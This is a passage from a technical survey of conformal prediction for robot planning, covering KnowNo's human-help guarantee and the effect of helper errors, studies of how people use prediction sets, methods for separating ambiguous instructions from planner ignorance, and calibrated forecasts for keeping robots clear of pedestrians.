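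Speed may also be a limitation. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples brought the total to as much as half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second. A robot that replans at that rate would need to sample faster or reuse a threshold for several steps.

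## What the guarantee assumes about the person who helps

KnowNo's guarantee needs a person who picks the right option whenever the prediction set contains it. Ren and colleagues call this giving help "faithfully". They assumed it in their experiments and list human error as a subject for future work. The assumption combines six requirements, and each can fail separately:

| The person must | Example of a failure |
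|---|---|
| be available | The robot asks which drawer to use after the person has left for work. |
| know the goal | A visitor answers instead of the person who gave the instruction, and guesses which mug she wanted. |
| understand the options as the robot means them | The robot offers "the left drawer", meaning its own left, to someone who is facing it. |
| recognise when no option is right | The robot offers a metal bowl and a gold-rimmed one for the microwave, and the person picks one instead of stopping the robot. |
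| choose correctly | The person wants the plastic bowl but taps the metal one. |
| want what the labeller wanted | The labeller took "clear the table" to mean loading the dishwasher, but this person washes up by hand. |

The fourth failure often leaves the guaranteed success rate unchanged, because a task already counts as failed in the proof if the set misses the right option. The person's slip still matters, since the robot then takes a wrong action instead of stopping harmlessly. The slip does lower the success rate when the right answer is "an option not listed here" and the set includes it, because the person then has to reject the listed actions and supply the missing one.

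The sixth failure affects coverage itself, because the threshold comes from the labeller's answers.

### The bound for a person who makes mistakes

Suppose the other premises hold. A task can then fail only if the set misses the right option, or if the robot asks and the person errs. By the union bound,

P(success) ≥ 1 − ε − P(the robot asks and the person errs) = 1 − ε − h × e,

where h is the help rate and e is the share of questions that the person answers wrongly or not at all. The bound holds even if the person errs mostly on the questions that the planner also finds hard.

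In the kitchen experiment, the robot asked for help with 67% of tasks. If the person answers 5% of questions incorrectly, the guaranteed rate falls from 0.85 to 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.816. If the person answers 20% incorrectly, it falls to 0.716.

The loss is larger when a task takes several steps. In the food-sorting experiment, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps, or an average of 1.74 times per three-step trial. If the person answers 5% of questions wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake in a trial is at most 1.74 × 0.05 = 0.087, which lowers the target of 0.75 to about 0.66.

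To use this bound, a team needs an estimate of e, which it can get by asking the helper questions with known answers. Someone with a true error rate of 5% would get 59 such questions right in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. A perfect score on 59 questions therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%, provided the person is as attentive in daily use as during the test.

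### When more questions bring more mistakes

Lowering ε makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues lowered ε from 0.25 to 0.01 on the simulated table, both the help rate and the success rate rose. Their helper never made mistakes, so the experiment could not show what happens when frequent questions make a person careless.

The table below compares a person whose error rate stays at 5% with one who tires. Only the first help rate comes from the kitchen experiment. The other help rates and all the error rates are assumptions.

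| ε | Help rate | Bound, steady person | Error rate, tiring person | Bound, tiring person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.816 | 5% | 0.816 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.860 | 10% | 0.820 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.902 | 20% | 0.760 |

For the person who tires, reducing ε from 0.15 to 0.05 lowers the bound by almost six percentage points. The actual success rate falls by the same amount if coverage is exactly on target and the person errs only on questions that include the right option. In general, reducing ε raises the bound only if h × e increases by less than ε decreases. If the robot always asks, its success rate can't exceed 1 − e.

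In the extreme case, the person always picks the first option out of habit. If the robot lists its options from most to least probable, it then does what it would have done without asking, so its plan success in the kitchen would be about 0.62 for any ε. Ren and colleagues recommend this order for tasks with several acceptable actions, but it could encourage the habit. Shuffling the list would make careless answers easier to detect, but their multi-step proof relies on the order.

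### How people use prediction sets

Experiments show that prediction sets help people, but that people often fail to pick the right answer from a set. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered randomised trial with three tasks. Participants identified everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, one group had no assistance, a second saw a model's three most probable answers, and a third saw a conformal set with about the same coverage. Each of the nine groups had 50 people, and another 150 took part in follow-up tests.

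People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three on every task, with p-values of 0.02 or less. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than with the fixed lists, and 0.8 to 1.0 higher than with no assistance. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The conformal sets contained the right answer in 91.8% of cases, so a helper who always recognised it would have scored 91.8%. In at least 32.7% of cases, people answered wrongly even though the set contained the right answer. The model's own first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and on the name task it was also more accurate than the people it was helping.

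Smaller sets helped more. When the researchers recalibrated the emotion model less carefully, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers at the same target coverage, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

A second experiment showed clearer limits on how much prediction sets help people. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images, choosing from 1,000 labels. For hard images, accuracy was 74.2% when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5, although 90% of the sets contained the right label in both cases. For images that were easy for the model despite added blur, snow or frost, every set contained the right label, but people who saw the sets chose it only 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for people who saw only the model's first choice. Relatively small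 sets did help with hard distorted images. Accuracy was 45.1% with these sets, compared with 16.9% for people who saw only the first choice and 23.6% for people who saw no predictions.

Later work by some of the first trial's researchers casts doubt on a remedy from the previous section, using a separate threshold for each type of task. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 600 people on three new tasks. In one, participants identified people's occupations from photographs, which were grouped by the age of the person shown. Separate thresholds gave every group nearly equal coverage, but they made the benefit to participants less equal on all three tasks. Reaching the coverage target for harder groups required larger sets, and people do worse with larger sets. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were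 9% lower than without assistance, though that difference could be due to chance.

If a robot used a separate threshold for dangerous instructions, it would probably list more options for them, so the person would be more likely to choose wrongly when a mistake does the most harm.

### What carries over to a robot's question

The error rates in these trials probably overstate how often people would answer wrongly when asked what they want. Participants had to work out a fact they didn't know, whereas someone who asked for a bowl usually knows which one they meant. KnowNo also offers at most five options, not 50. The trials are a better guide to questions about facts, such as whether a bowl is safe in the microwave. A person may be unable to answer some of these.

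Other differences make the results look too favourable. In the first trial, conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A robot acts alone in those cases and asks for help only in the others, where people were less accurate. Participants also earned a bonus for correct answers and saw the right answer after each response. They answered 50 or 100 questions in one sitting, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would perform after answering a robot's questions every day for months.

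How the robot states its confidence may also mislead people. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against reading average coverage as the probability that a particular set is right. In the first trial, the wording on the screen encouraged this reading: "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" appeared above a set. Coverage may be lower for the larger sets that lead a robot to ask. If the robot quotes the average, the person may pick the least bad option when they should stop the robot.

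*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to a robot's question, a wildfire game. At each step, a player chose a burning tile on a map, and the software allowed only tiles that an AI agent scored close to its highest-scoring tile. Across 1,600 participants, players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The method has no coverage target. It searches for the threshold that gives people the best results, which takes their mistakes into account. A team building a robot could choose ε in the same way, by measuring task success with real users at several values.

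### Helpers who refuse or lack expertise

Few conformal guarantees from 2025 and 2026 seem to account for a helper's errors, delays or burden. Liu and colleagues' whole-task calibration could cover errors, but only if a real person answered the robot's questions during the calibration runs and behaved the same way after deployment. They used a trained policy as the expert, which doesn't get tired as a person can.

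Most of the related work instead includes a model of the helper in the robot's decision-making. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to agree to help. In one example, the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats a remote operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress as hidden variables. Its robot aims to ask only when help is likely to be useful.

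In another approach, described in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person proposes a set of answers and the AI refines it. If a robot worked this way, its options could include an action that its planner had not generated, but the person would have to do more than pick from a list.

### An expert who changes

A fixed threshold can't adapt if the person starts to want something different. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) updates the threshold while the robot works. The robot first learns from an expert's demonstrations. In use, it predicts an action with a prediction region around it and asks the expert to take over when the region is too large. The expert can also step in unasked. The robot later retrains on the expert's actions.

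After step t, the threshold changes by the rule

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γₜ/pₜ) × (errₜ − ε) × obsₜ.

Here obsₜ is 1 if the expert showed the right action at that step and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the probability of getting this feedback. Similarly, errₜ is 1 if the expert's action was outside the region and 0 otherwise. The step size γₜ sets how fast the threshold moves. Suppose ε = 0.1, γₜ = 0.01 and pₜ = 0.2. The threshold then rises by 0.045 when the expert shows an action outside the region, falls by 0.005 when the action shown is inside it, and stays the same when there is no feedback. Dividing by pₜ makes each observation count five times as much, because the robot gets feedback on only one step in five on average.

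The guarantee does not require exchangeability, so the expert may change at any time. With a constant step size and feedback probability, the average miss rate over T steps differs from ε by at most

B/(γT) + 1/(pT),

where B is the largest possible score. With B = 0.1 and the values above, this is 0.15 after 100 steps and 0.015 after 1,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's tasks are finite, and their method resets the threshold at the start of each round of use, so the bound may still be loose when the round ends.

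They state the bound for every run, but their proof supports it only on average over when feedback arrives. With the same numbers, the bound after 20 steps is 0.75. But the robot has a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of receiving no feedback in those steps. If that happens and its region is too small throughout, the region misses every time, and the miss rate is 0.9 above the target.

In a simulation, the robot carried a cup to the expert's preferred place, which the expert changed in the fifth round. The expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to about 60% in that round, compared with about 30% for EnsembleDAgger, a method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. The two methods performed about equally well when the expert's preference stayed the same and when only the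 robot's starting position changed.

The researchers then tested a real robot arm that had learned to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. When the expert switched to a zigzag, the robot asked for more help than it did with EnsembleDAgger and learned a clearer zigzag after retraining.

This method allows the expert's wishes to change after the original demonstrations, but it still assumes that the expert answers every question, and it treats every answer as correct. If a tired expert gives a careless answer, the robot adjusts its threshold to that answer and later trains on it. The robot also needs to know pₜ, the chance of unrequested feedback at each step. The experiments fixed this at 20%, but real people are more likely to step in when they see a mistake. If the robot uses a constant rate, it will get feedback on a larger share of its misses than that rate implies, set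 the threshold too high and ask too often.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) also deals with occasional feedback, and it cites a method from the same year for labels that are wrong at random. Mistakes caused by fatigue or habit become more common as the robot asks more questions, so they are not random in this sense.

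## Telling an ambiguous instruction from a planner that does not know

Asking the user is the right response to some kinds of uncertainty and a poor response to others, because users can supply only what they know. An instruction is ambiguous if it fits several goals in the scene, and only the speaker can settle which one they want. In other cases, the instruction has one sensible reading, but the planner lacks the knowledge or skill to follow it. In principle, a team could tell the two apart by putting many speakers in the same scene with the same instruction and asking what they want. Their answers would differ if the instruction were ambiguous and agree if the only problem were the planner's lack of knowledge or skill.

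Suppose a metal bowl and a plastic bowl stand on the counter. "Bring me the bowl" is ambiguous. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is clear to anyone who knows that metal doesn't belong there. A planner that doesn't know this may give 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one in both cases. With the threshold probability of 0.38 from the first section's example, both bowls enter the prediction set both times, and the robot asks the same question. Small changes to the scene call for other responses:

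| Situation | What is missing | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the bowl" | The speaker's choice | Ask |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave", and the planner doesn't know about metal | General knowledge | Learn |
| Same instruction, but the camera can't tell which bowl is metal | An observation | Look again |
| Same instruction, but the gripper can't hold the plastic bowl | A skill | Learn from a demonstration |
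| Same instruction, but only the metal bowl is there | A safe way to comply | Decline and explain |

Asking often works in the second row too, because most users know about metal and will pick the plastic bowl. The task then counts as a success, but the robot asks the same unnecessary question the next day.

### Why coverage can't separate the two

In one hypothetical calibration set, every task is "Bring me the bowl", and half the speakers want one bowl and half want the other. In a second set, every task requires a microwave-safe bowl, and the planner doesn't know which one is safe. If the planner always gives each bowl a probability of 0.5, every calibration score in both sets is 0.5, so the threshold, prediction sets, coverage and help rate are the same. Calibration uses only the score of the right answer, which doesn't show whether another answer would also have been reasonable.

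Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance and remains however much one learns, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Ambiguity resembles the aleatoric kind because no amount of general training data reveals which bowl this speaker wants, but a single question can remove it. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) classifies both unclear instructions and unfamiliar tasks as epistemic, and uses a separate category, "intrinsic" uncertainty, for the chance that a plan fails anyway.

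Their method, CURE, estimates these quantities separately but then combines them into one number:

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6a)p + 30d,

where a is 1 for an ambiguous instruction and 0 for a clear one, p is the expected success rate of the plan, and d measures how unfamiliar the task is. For a familiar task (d = 0), an ambiguous instruction with a perfect plan gives U = 0.6, and so does a clear instruction with a plan that works 40% of the time. The robot can no longer tell from U whether to ask or to learn. Estimating ambiguity separately did help to predict failures. On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, the rank correlation with actual success was 0.336 for KnowNo's highest option probability, 0.433 for simply asking a language model whether the instruction was ambiguous, and 0.454 for CURE. Yin and colleagues haven't calibrated U to success rates, so it carries no guarantee.

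Improving the planner shows the difference between ambiguity and ignorance. Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo on 200 clear and 200 ambiguous kitchen instructions with two OpenAI models. It asked for help with 67.0% of the clear instructions when using GPT-3.5, but only 36.5% when using GPT-4 Turbo. For the ambiguous instructions, the rate barely changed, from 86.5% to 85.5%, because the stronger model's better knowledge of kitchens did not reveal what the speaker wanted.

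*AmbiK* sorts its 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks by what the robot needs to resolve them. In 42%, the answer depends on a preference, such as a ceramic or a glass mug for coffee, and the robot should always ask. In 42.5%, common sense should usually be enough, for example to choose an appliance for toasting bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, where an obvious question is less annoying. Each task has an unambiguous version that differs by a few words. KnowNo with GPT-4 produced a larger prediction set for the ambiguous version in only 16% of pairs, and the best combination of method and model reached 44%. Set size was evidently a weak sign of ambiguity, though all the models are from 2024 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

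### Introspective planning

Liang and colleagues try to fill gaps in the planner's knowledge before calibration, so that the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the instruction. They first build a store of worked examples. For each of 400 tasks, the language model writes candidate actions, a person marks the valid ones, and the model explains why they are valid. Giving the model the valid actions first keeps persuasive arguments for wrong ones out of the store.

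When a new instruction arrives, the robot goes through these steps:

1. The model writes candidate actions.
2. The software retrieves the three stored examples whose instructions are closest in meaning.
3. With these in its prompt, the model explains which candidates fit the request and are safe.
4. Given that explanation, the model scores the candidates' letters, and the robot applies the calibrated threshold as in KnowNo.

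The threshold comes from another 400 tasks that went through the same steps, so the explanation is part of the score function and the usual coverage proof applies. In the uncalibrated version, the model lists the valid actions directly after step 3.

Success and help rates can't show whether the method separates ambiguity from ignorance, so Liang and colleagues added other measures. The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the prediction set contains all the valid actions and nothing else. For "Bring me the bowl", the exact set is both bowls, and for the microwave it is the plastic bowl alone. Over-asking is the share of clear tasks in which the robot asks anyway. Two further measures count sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction and sets with an unsafe option. These are 2024 results with GPT-4 Turbo on the 200 safety-weighted kitchen tasks, in percent:

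| Measure | KnowNo | Plain prompt, uncalibrated | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 37.5 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 93.0 |
| Over-asking | 51.3 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Option that doesn't fit | 51.0 | 11.5 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe option in the set | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe action without asking | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The second column is the most informative comparison for KnowNo, because it shows a plain prompt in which the model lists the options it considers valid, without a threshold. The plain prompt's success rate was 82.5%, against 84.5% for KnowNo, a difference well within chance. But KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear tasks, and the plain prompt on about one in 26. A single threshold has to be lenient enough for the hard tasks, so it also lets wrong options into the sets for easy tasks. With introspective planning,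 the right action usually scores higher, so the threshold can be stricter.

On a separate test of safety-critical tasks, such as choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave, KnowNo covered the right answer 83% of the time, close to its 85% target. But 64% of its sets contained an unsafe option, so it would regularly have offered users a dangerous choice, and only 22% of its sets were exact. The uncalibrated introspective planner covered the right answer 93% of the time, with an unsafe option in 6% of its sets and 90% of them exact.

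The method needs a person to label the stored examples, though about 200 examples worked nearly as well as 400 on these tasks. It also roughly doubled the cost of running the model. When a set has several members, the robot can still only ask for help. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish types of uncertainty and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in safety-critical systems.

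They also tried to calibrate for the exact set by having the model evaluate every combination of options. The guarantee is then that the true combination passes the threshold. With five options there are 32 combinations, and so many passed that the method did worse than ordinary calibration.

### Acting, asking or learning

Yuan and colleagues use a less demanding target, which is that the set should contain every suitable option, possibly with others. Their vision-language model checks descriptions of what ten sampled motions would do, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The score of a calibration episode is

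s̄ = max over steps t and suitable options y of 1 − p(y | xₜ).

KnowNo also scores a plan by its worst step, but within each step it uses the suitable option with the highest probability. Suppose the instruction is "just put the cup away", there are two bins, and the model gives 0.60 to the left one, 0.35 to the right one and 0.05 to "none of the above". KnowNo's score is 0.40, while the new score is 0.65. If many calibration cases look like this, KnowNo's threshold can admit only the left bin, so the robot guesses and puts the cup there, whereas the new threshold admits both bins.

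The robot acts if only one motion remains, asks a question if several options remain, and calls a person to steer the arm if only "none of the above" remains. Once it has an answer to its question, it rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks again. It later learns from the person's corrections.

The theorem proves that the set contains every suitable option with probability 1 − ε, which is narrower than Yuan and colleagues' claim that it ensures the right choice among these responses in a fraction 1 − ε of scenarios. The narrower result is enough to justify acting and learning. At least one option is always suitable, because "none of the above" counts when every motion is wrong, so if a set covers all suitable options and has only one member, that member is the only suitable one. But a set can also have two members because the model is unsure about a clear instruction, and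 the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens. If the robot can't tell from the camera image which bowl is plastic, the user's answer "the plastic one" doesn't help, and the rule gives the robot no option to look again.

How often the robot asks needlessly depends on the model's probabilities. To improve them, Yuan and colleagues split the judgement in two:

p(y) = sum over possible goals θ of p(y | θ) × p(θ | instruction).

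The model lists the goals the speaker might have, estimates how likely each is, and then scores the options separately for each goal. The goal probabilities capture ambiguity, and the scores for each goal capture what the robot can do. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate motions end at the right-hand hole. If the model gives a 60% probability that the speaker is right-handed, "right-hand hole" gets about 0.6 and "none of the above" about 0.4. The robot asks for clarification, and if the answer is "left", the next check should leave only "none of the above", so the robot requests a demonstration. When the model scored the options without separating the goals, it strongly favoured the right-hand hole.

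In simulation and on two real tasks, this score met the coverage target with fewer unnecessary questions than a direct request for probabilities or step-by-step reasoning, which led the robot to ask about almost everything. The cup task also shows what the robot did after the check. Over 20 ambiguous instructions, the outcomes were:

| Method | Right action | Wrong action | Justified call for help | Needless call for help |
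|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn, an uncalibrated predecessor | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| The same after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration and questions cut the number of trials with wrong actions from eight to two. After training, the robot succeeded more often but also made four wrong moves, since it no longer called for help. With 20 trials, a change from two to four may be due to chance. On the simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, final success was only 70% for clear instructions and 65% for ambiguous ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

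The distinction also saved human effort. People steered the robot for 6% of steps on the cup task, compared with 16% under EnsembleDAgger, and for 5% compared with 26% on the real block task. EnsembleDAgger's copies of the policy may disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work and no help is needed. A spoken question counts as one step in these figures, however long the person takes to answer. The robot also needs recalibration after each round of training.

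### Commands that are impossible, and objects out of sight

An earlier system, *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), classifies commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible for the robot receiving them. With coffee and bread in view, "he looks tired, can you help him?" is clear for a cooking robot, infeasible for a cleaning robot and ambiguous for a massage robot.

CLARA prompts the language model 15 times with different worked examples and a reshuffled list of objects, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A large spread shows that the model is uncertain but not why, so CLARA then asks it whether the robot could carry out the command. If the model answers no, CLARA classifies the command as infeasible. Otherwise it classifies the command as ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the user. With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, CLARA correctly classified 71.0% of the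 commands in a 5,222-command dataset, and 89% in 18 trials with a real robot.

CLARA treats a command as uncertain if its spread is above the 80th percentile of the spread on clear commands. Unlike a conformal prediction set, this cut-off limits how often the robot asks about clear commands. If new clear commands resemble those used to set the cut-off, CLARA will treat about 20% of them as uncertain. The rounding rule from the first section would turn this into a guarantee against over-asking, but it would not limit how many ambiguous commands the robot carries out on a guess.

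Park and colleagues also report that CLARA handles unseen objects badly. If the robot has to find something that isn't yet in view, it treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user, who may not know where the object is either. Zhang and colleagues' household robots instead explore until they are confident of the answer to a question, such as whether the television is on. They use conformal calibration to choose which observations to share with one another, not to decide whether to ask a person.

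### Software agents that ask for clarification

Language-model agents that write software or do other computer work face the same choice. Most recent work measures or trains their behaviour without a conformal guarantee. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to decide when a question is worth asking. The agent asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they decided correctly, which suggests that some over-asked, as robots can, when instructions were clear.

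*AM-Bench* (2026) separates goals with missing information from goals with several readings. Agents initially succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often on goals with missing information than on goals with several readings. The benchmark estimates that, if the agents' questions were answered, they would succeed 5.0 points more often on the goals with missing information. A plausible reason is that an agent can sometimes guess the right reading of an ambiguous goal, but has little basis for guessing missing information.

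*SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closest to measuring ambiguity and ignorance separately. A coding agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software. It receives one score for answering questions about the requirements and another for whether the software passes its tests. An agent that scores high on the first and low on the second understood the request but lacked the skill to build it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also separates the part that asks questions from the part that writes code, and it considers whether users can answer those questions at all.

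The exception is the work of Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, who give a conformal guarantee that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. Their framework has an adjustable setting λ, and higher values make the system more cautious. For each calibration conversation, the designer records whether the questions were sufficient at each value of λ. The calibrated value is the smallest at which the share of sufficient conversations is at least

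(1 − ε) × (N + 1)/N.

With 99 calibration conversations and ε = 0.1, at least 90 must be sufficient. A new conversation then meets the standard with probability at least 0.9, averaged over calibration sets. This holds if the conversations are exchangeable and raising λ does not make results worse on average.

This guarantee limits asking too little, so a chatbot can satisfy it by asking every question it can think of. CLARA's cut-off limits asking too much. A designer who wants both limits could use clear instructions to set the threshold, so that the system asks about at most 10% of them, and then count how many ambiguous instructions it misses. If it misses too many, moving the threshold would only reduce one error by increasing the other, and the designer needs a score that better separates clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

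## Keeping clear of pedestrians and vehicles with calibrated forecasts

A robot can't ask everyone at a crossing where they will be in two seconds, so it has to forecast their positions and allow for the error. The calibrated disc from the first section accounts for the error in one forecast position at one moment. Lindemann and colleagues extend this to a whole run and limit the probability that the robot comes too close to anyone at any point.

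### From forecast errors to a constraint

Their method starts with a forecaster, which uses the positions of all pedestrians up to time t to predict their later positions. Any forecaster would work, and they used a social LSTM, a neural network that follows each pedestrian's path and shares information between neighbouring pedestrians.

The forecaster then runs on the N recorded scenes of the calibration set. For each time t and each later time τ, a scene's score is the distance between a pedestrian's forecast and actual positions, or the largest such distance if there are several pedestrians. The radius r(τ|t) is the k-th smallest of the N scores. Because of the union bound, the permitted failure rate for each radius is ε/T instead of ε. For N = 2,000, ε = 0.05 and T = 20,

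k = ⌈2,001 × 0.9975⌉ = 1,996,

so each radius is the fifth-largest error in 2,000 scenes. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds up the failure rates in the same way but lets them differ from step to step.

The last part is the controller. Let d(x, Y) be the distance from a robot at x to the nearest of the pedestrians at Y, minus the required 0.5 m. The requirement is that d never falls below zero. At time t, the controller looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies

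d(x_τ, Ŷ(τ|t)) ≥ L × r(τ|t) for τ = t + 1, …, t + H,

where Ŷ(τ|t) is the forecast, H is the number of steps the robot plans ahead, and L is the Lipschitz constant of d. This constant is the most that d can change when the pedestrians' positions change by one unit. A distance changes by at most one metre if a pedestrian moves one metre, so L = 1 here. If d were in centimetres and positions in metres, L would be 100.

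Suppose the radius is 0.10 m for the next step and 0.60 m for eight steps ahead. To stay at least 0.50 m from the pedestrian, the robot must plan to be at least 0.60 m from the forecast position at the next step and at least 1.10 m from it at the eighth. If it plans to be 0.62 m away at the next step and the pedestrian is 0.08 m closer than forecast, the actual distance is 0.54 m. An error of 0.15 m could reduce the distance to 0.47 m. At any given time step, next-step errors above 0.10 m should occur in at most one scene in 400.

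### Why the robot keeps its distance

The theorem applies to a robot that replans at every step using new measurements. If the optimisation has a solution at every step, the robot keeps the required distance at all T steps with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over calibration sets.

To prove it, take any step t. The robot executes the first input of its plan and arrives at the planned position x_{t+1}. Since d changes by at most L times the forecast error,

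actual d ≥ planned d − L × forecast error ≥ L × r(t+1|t) − L × forecast error.

The right-hand side is at least zero if the forecast error is at most r(t+1|t). The error exceeds this bound with probability at most ε/T at each step, so the probability that it does so at least once during the run is at most ε.

This proof uses only the one-step-ahead radii. It would still hold if the radii for later steps were far too small, because the robot replans before it acts on them. The later radii matter in practice because a robot that planned only one step ahead might drive at full speed towards a pedestrian and be unable to brake in time, which would leave the next optimisation without a solution.

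The theorem assumes that the optimisation can always be solved. If it can't be solved in some runs, the guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged to the others. Suppose it stays solvable in 90% of runs. Forecasts may miss in up to 5% of all runs, and those misses could all fall within the 90%, so the failure rate there could reach 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%. The failure rate in the remaining 10% has no guaranteed limit.

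*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) removes part of this assumption. Its constraints never become stricter over time, so a position allowed at a future step remains allowed when the robot replans. The rest of the old plan is therefore always a solution, and the problem only has to be solvable at the start. But the first plan has to cover the whole run, including the end, when the discs are largest.

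The proof also assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, that it measures positions without error, and that pedestrians don't react to it. The proof covers only the moments when the robot checks its distance. With half-second steps and a closing speed of up to 4 m/s, the robot could be as much as 1 m closer to a pedestrian between two checks than at either of them. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) derives prediction regions for the times in between by assuming a limit on how fast positions can change.

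### Simulated crowds and a simulated car

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration scenes, 500 test scenes and 20-step runs of 2.5 seconds each. At ε = 0.05, the discs drawn at the start contained all the pedestrians at every step in 498 of the 500 scenes. The target allows 25 misses, so the discs were larger than necessary, as expected from the union bound. This tests forecasts up to 20 steps ahead, whereas the theorem relies on one-step forecasts. Compared with following the first plan to the end, replanning reduced the average value of the planner's objective, which penalises high speed, from 414 to 367.

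The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. A car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, replanning twice a second for 30 seconds and looking five seconds ahead. In 100 test runs, it broke the distance requirement once.

Lindemann and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theorem, but they had changed the method in three ways that the theorem doesn't allow. First, they calibrated the radii for 30 steps, while a run has 60, so the union bound limits failures to 10% of runs instead of 5%. They said they had too little calibration data for 60 steps, but their 1,500 scenes would have been just enough if they had set each radius to the largest error it was calibrated on. Second, they found that the radius for a given look-ahead time was similar throughout the run and used the smallest value everywhere, which makes some discs too small. Third, they added slack to the constraint,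 which lets the optimiser violate it for a penalty, because their simple model of the car didn't match the simulated one and the problem could otherwise have become unsolvable.

The result is still good evidence about the modified controller. If its true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing at most one failure in 100 runs would be only 3.7%. The one-step discs contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, compared with a target of 99.83%. Planning the entire run in advance had no solution in this scenario, which shows how restrictive it is to require a full plan at the start.

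### Adjusting the discs during the run

If the pedestrians in use behave differently from those in the calibration scenes, fixed radii can be wrong throughout. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, compute the radii from errors the robot has just observed. At time t, the robot can check the one-step forecast it made one step ago, the two-step forecast it made two steps ago, and so on. For each look-ahead time, it keeps a separate working failure rate ε_t and updates it by the rule

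ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the actual position was outside the disc and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The new radius is the usual conformal threshold at level ε_{t+1}, taken from recent errors.

Suppose ε = 0.05, γ = 0.05, ε_t starts at 0.05, and the robot keeps the last 30 errors. The radius is then the largest of the 30. After a miss, ε_t drops to 0.0025, and 30 errors are too few for so low a rate, so the radius becomes infinite. In practice, the robot instead uses a cap based on how far an obstacle can move in one step. Each covered step raises ε_t by 0.0025, so the robot needs 12 of them before it returns to a radius based on actual errors.

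The rule needs no exchangeability. Over T steps, average one-step coverage is at least

1 − ε − (ε₀ + γ)/(γT),

where ε₀ is the starting value. With the numbers above, this is 0.85 after 20 steps and 0.948 after 1,000.

This average doesn't bound the probability of a collision in a run. If a run has 20 steps and the robot's disc misses once in each run, average coverage is 95%, as intended, but every run contains a miss. With the fixed radii, at most 5% of runs contain one. The misses may also come at the worst moments, such as when someone turns sharply in front of the robot. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its method, which is guaranteed to approach the target over a whole deployment but not within a single task.

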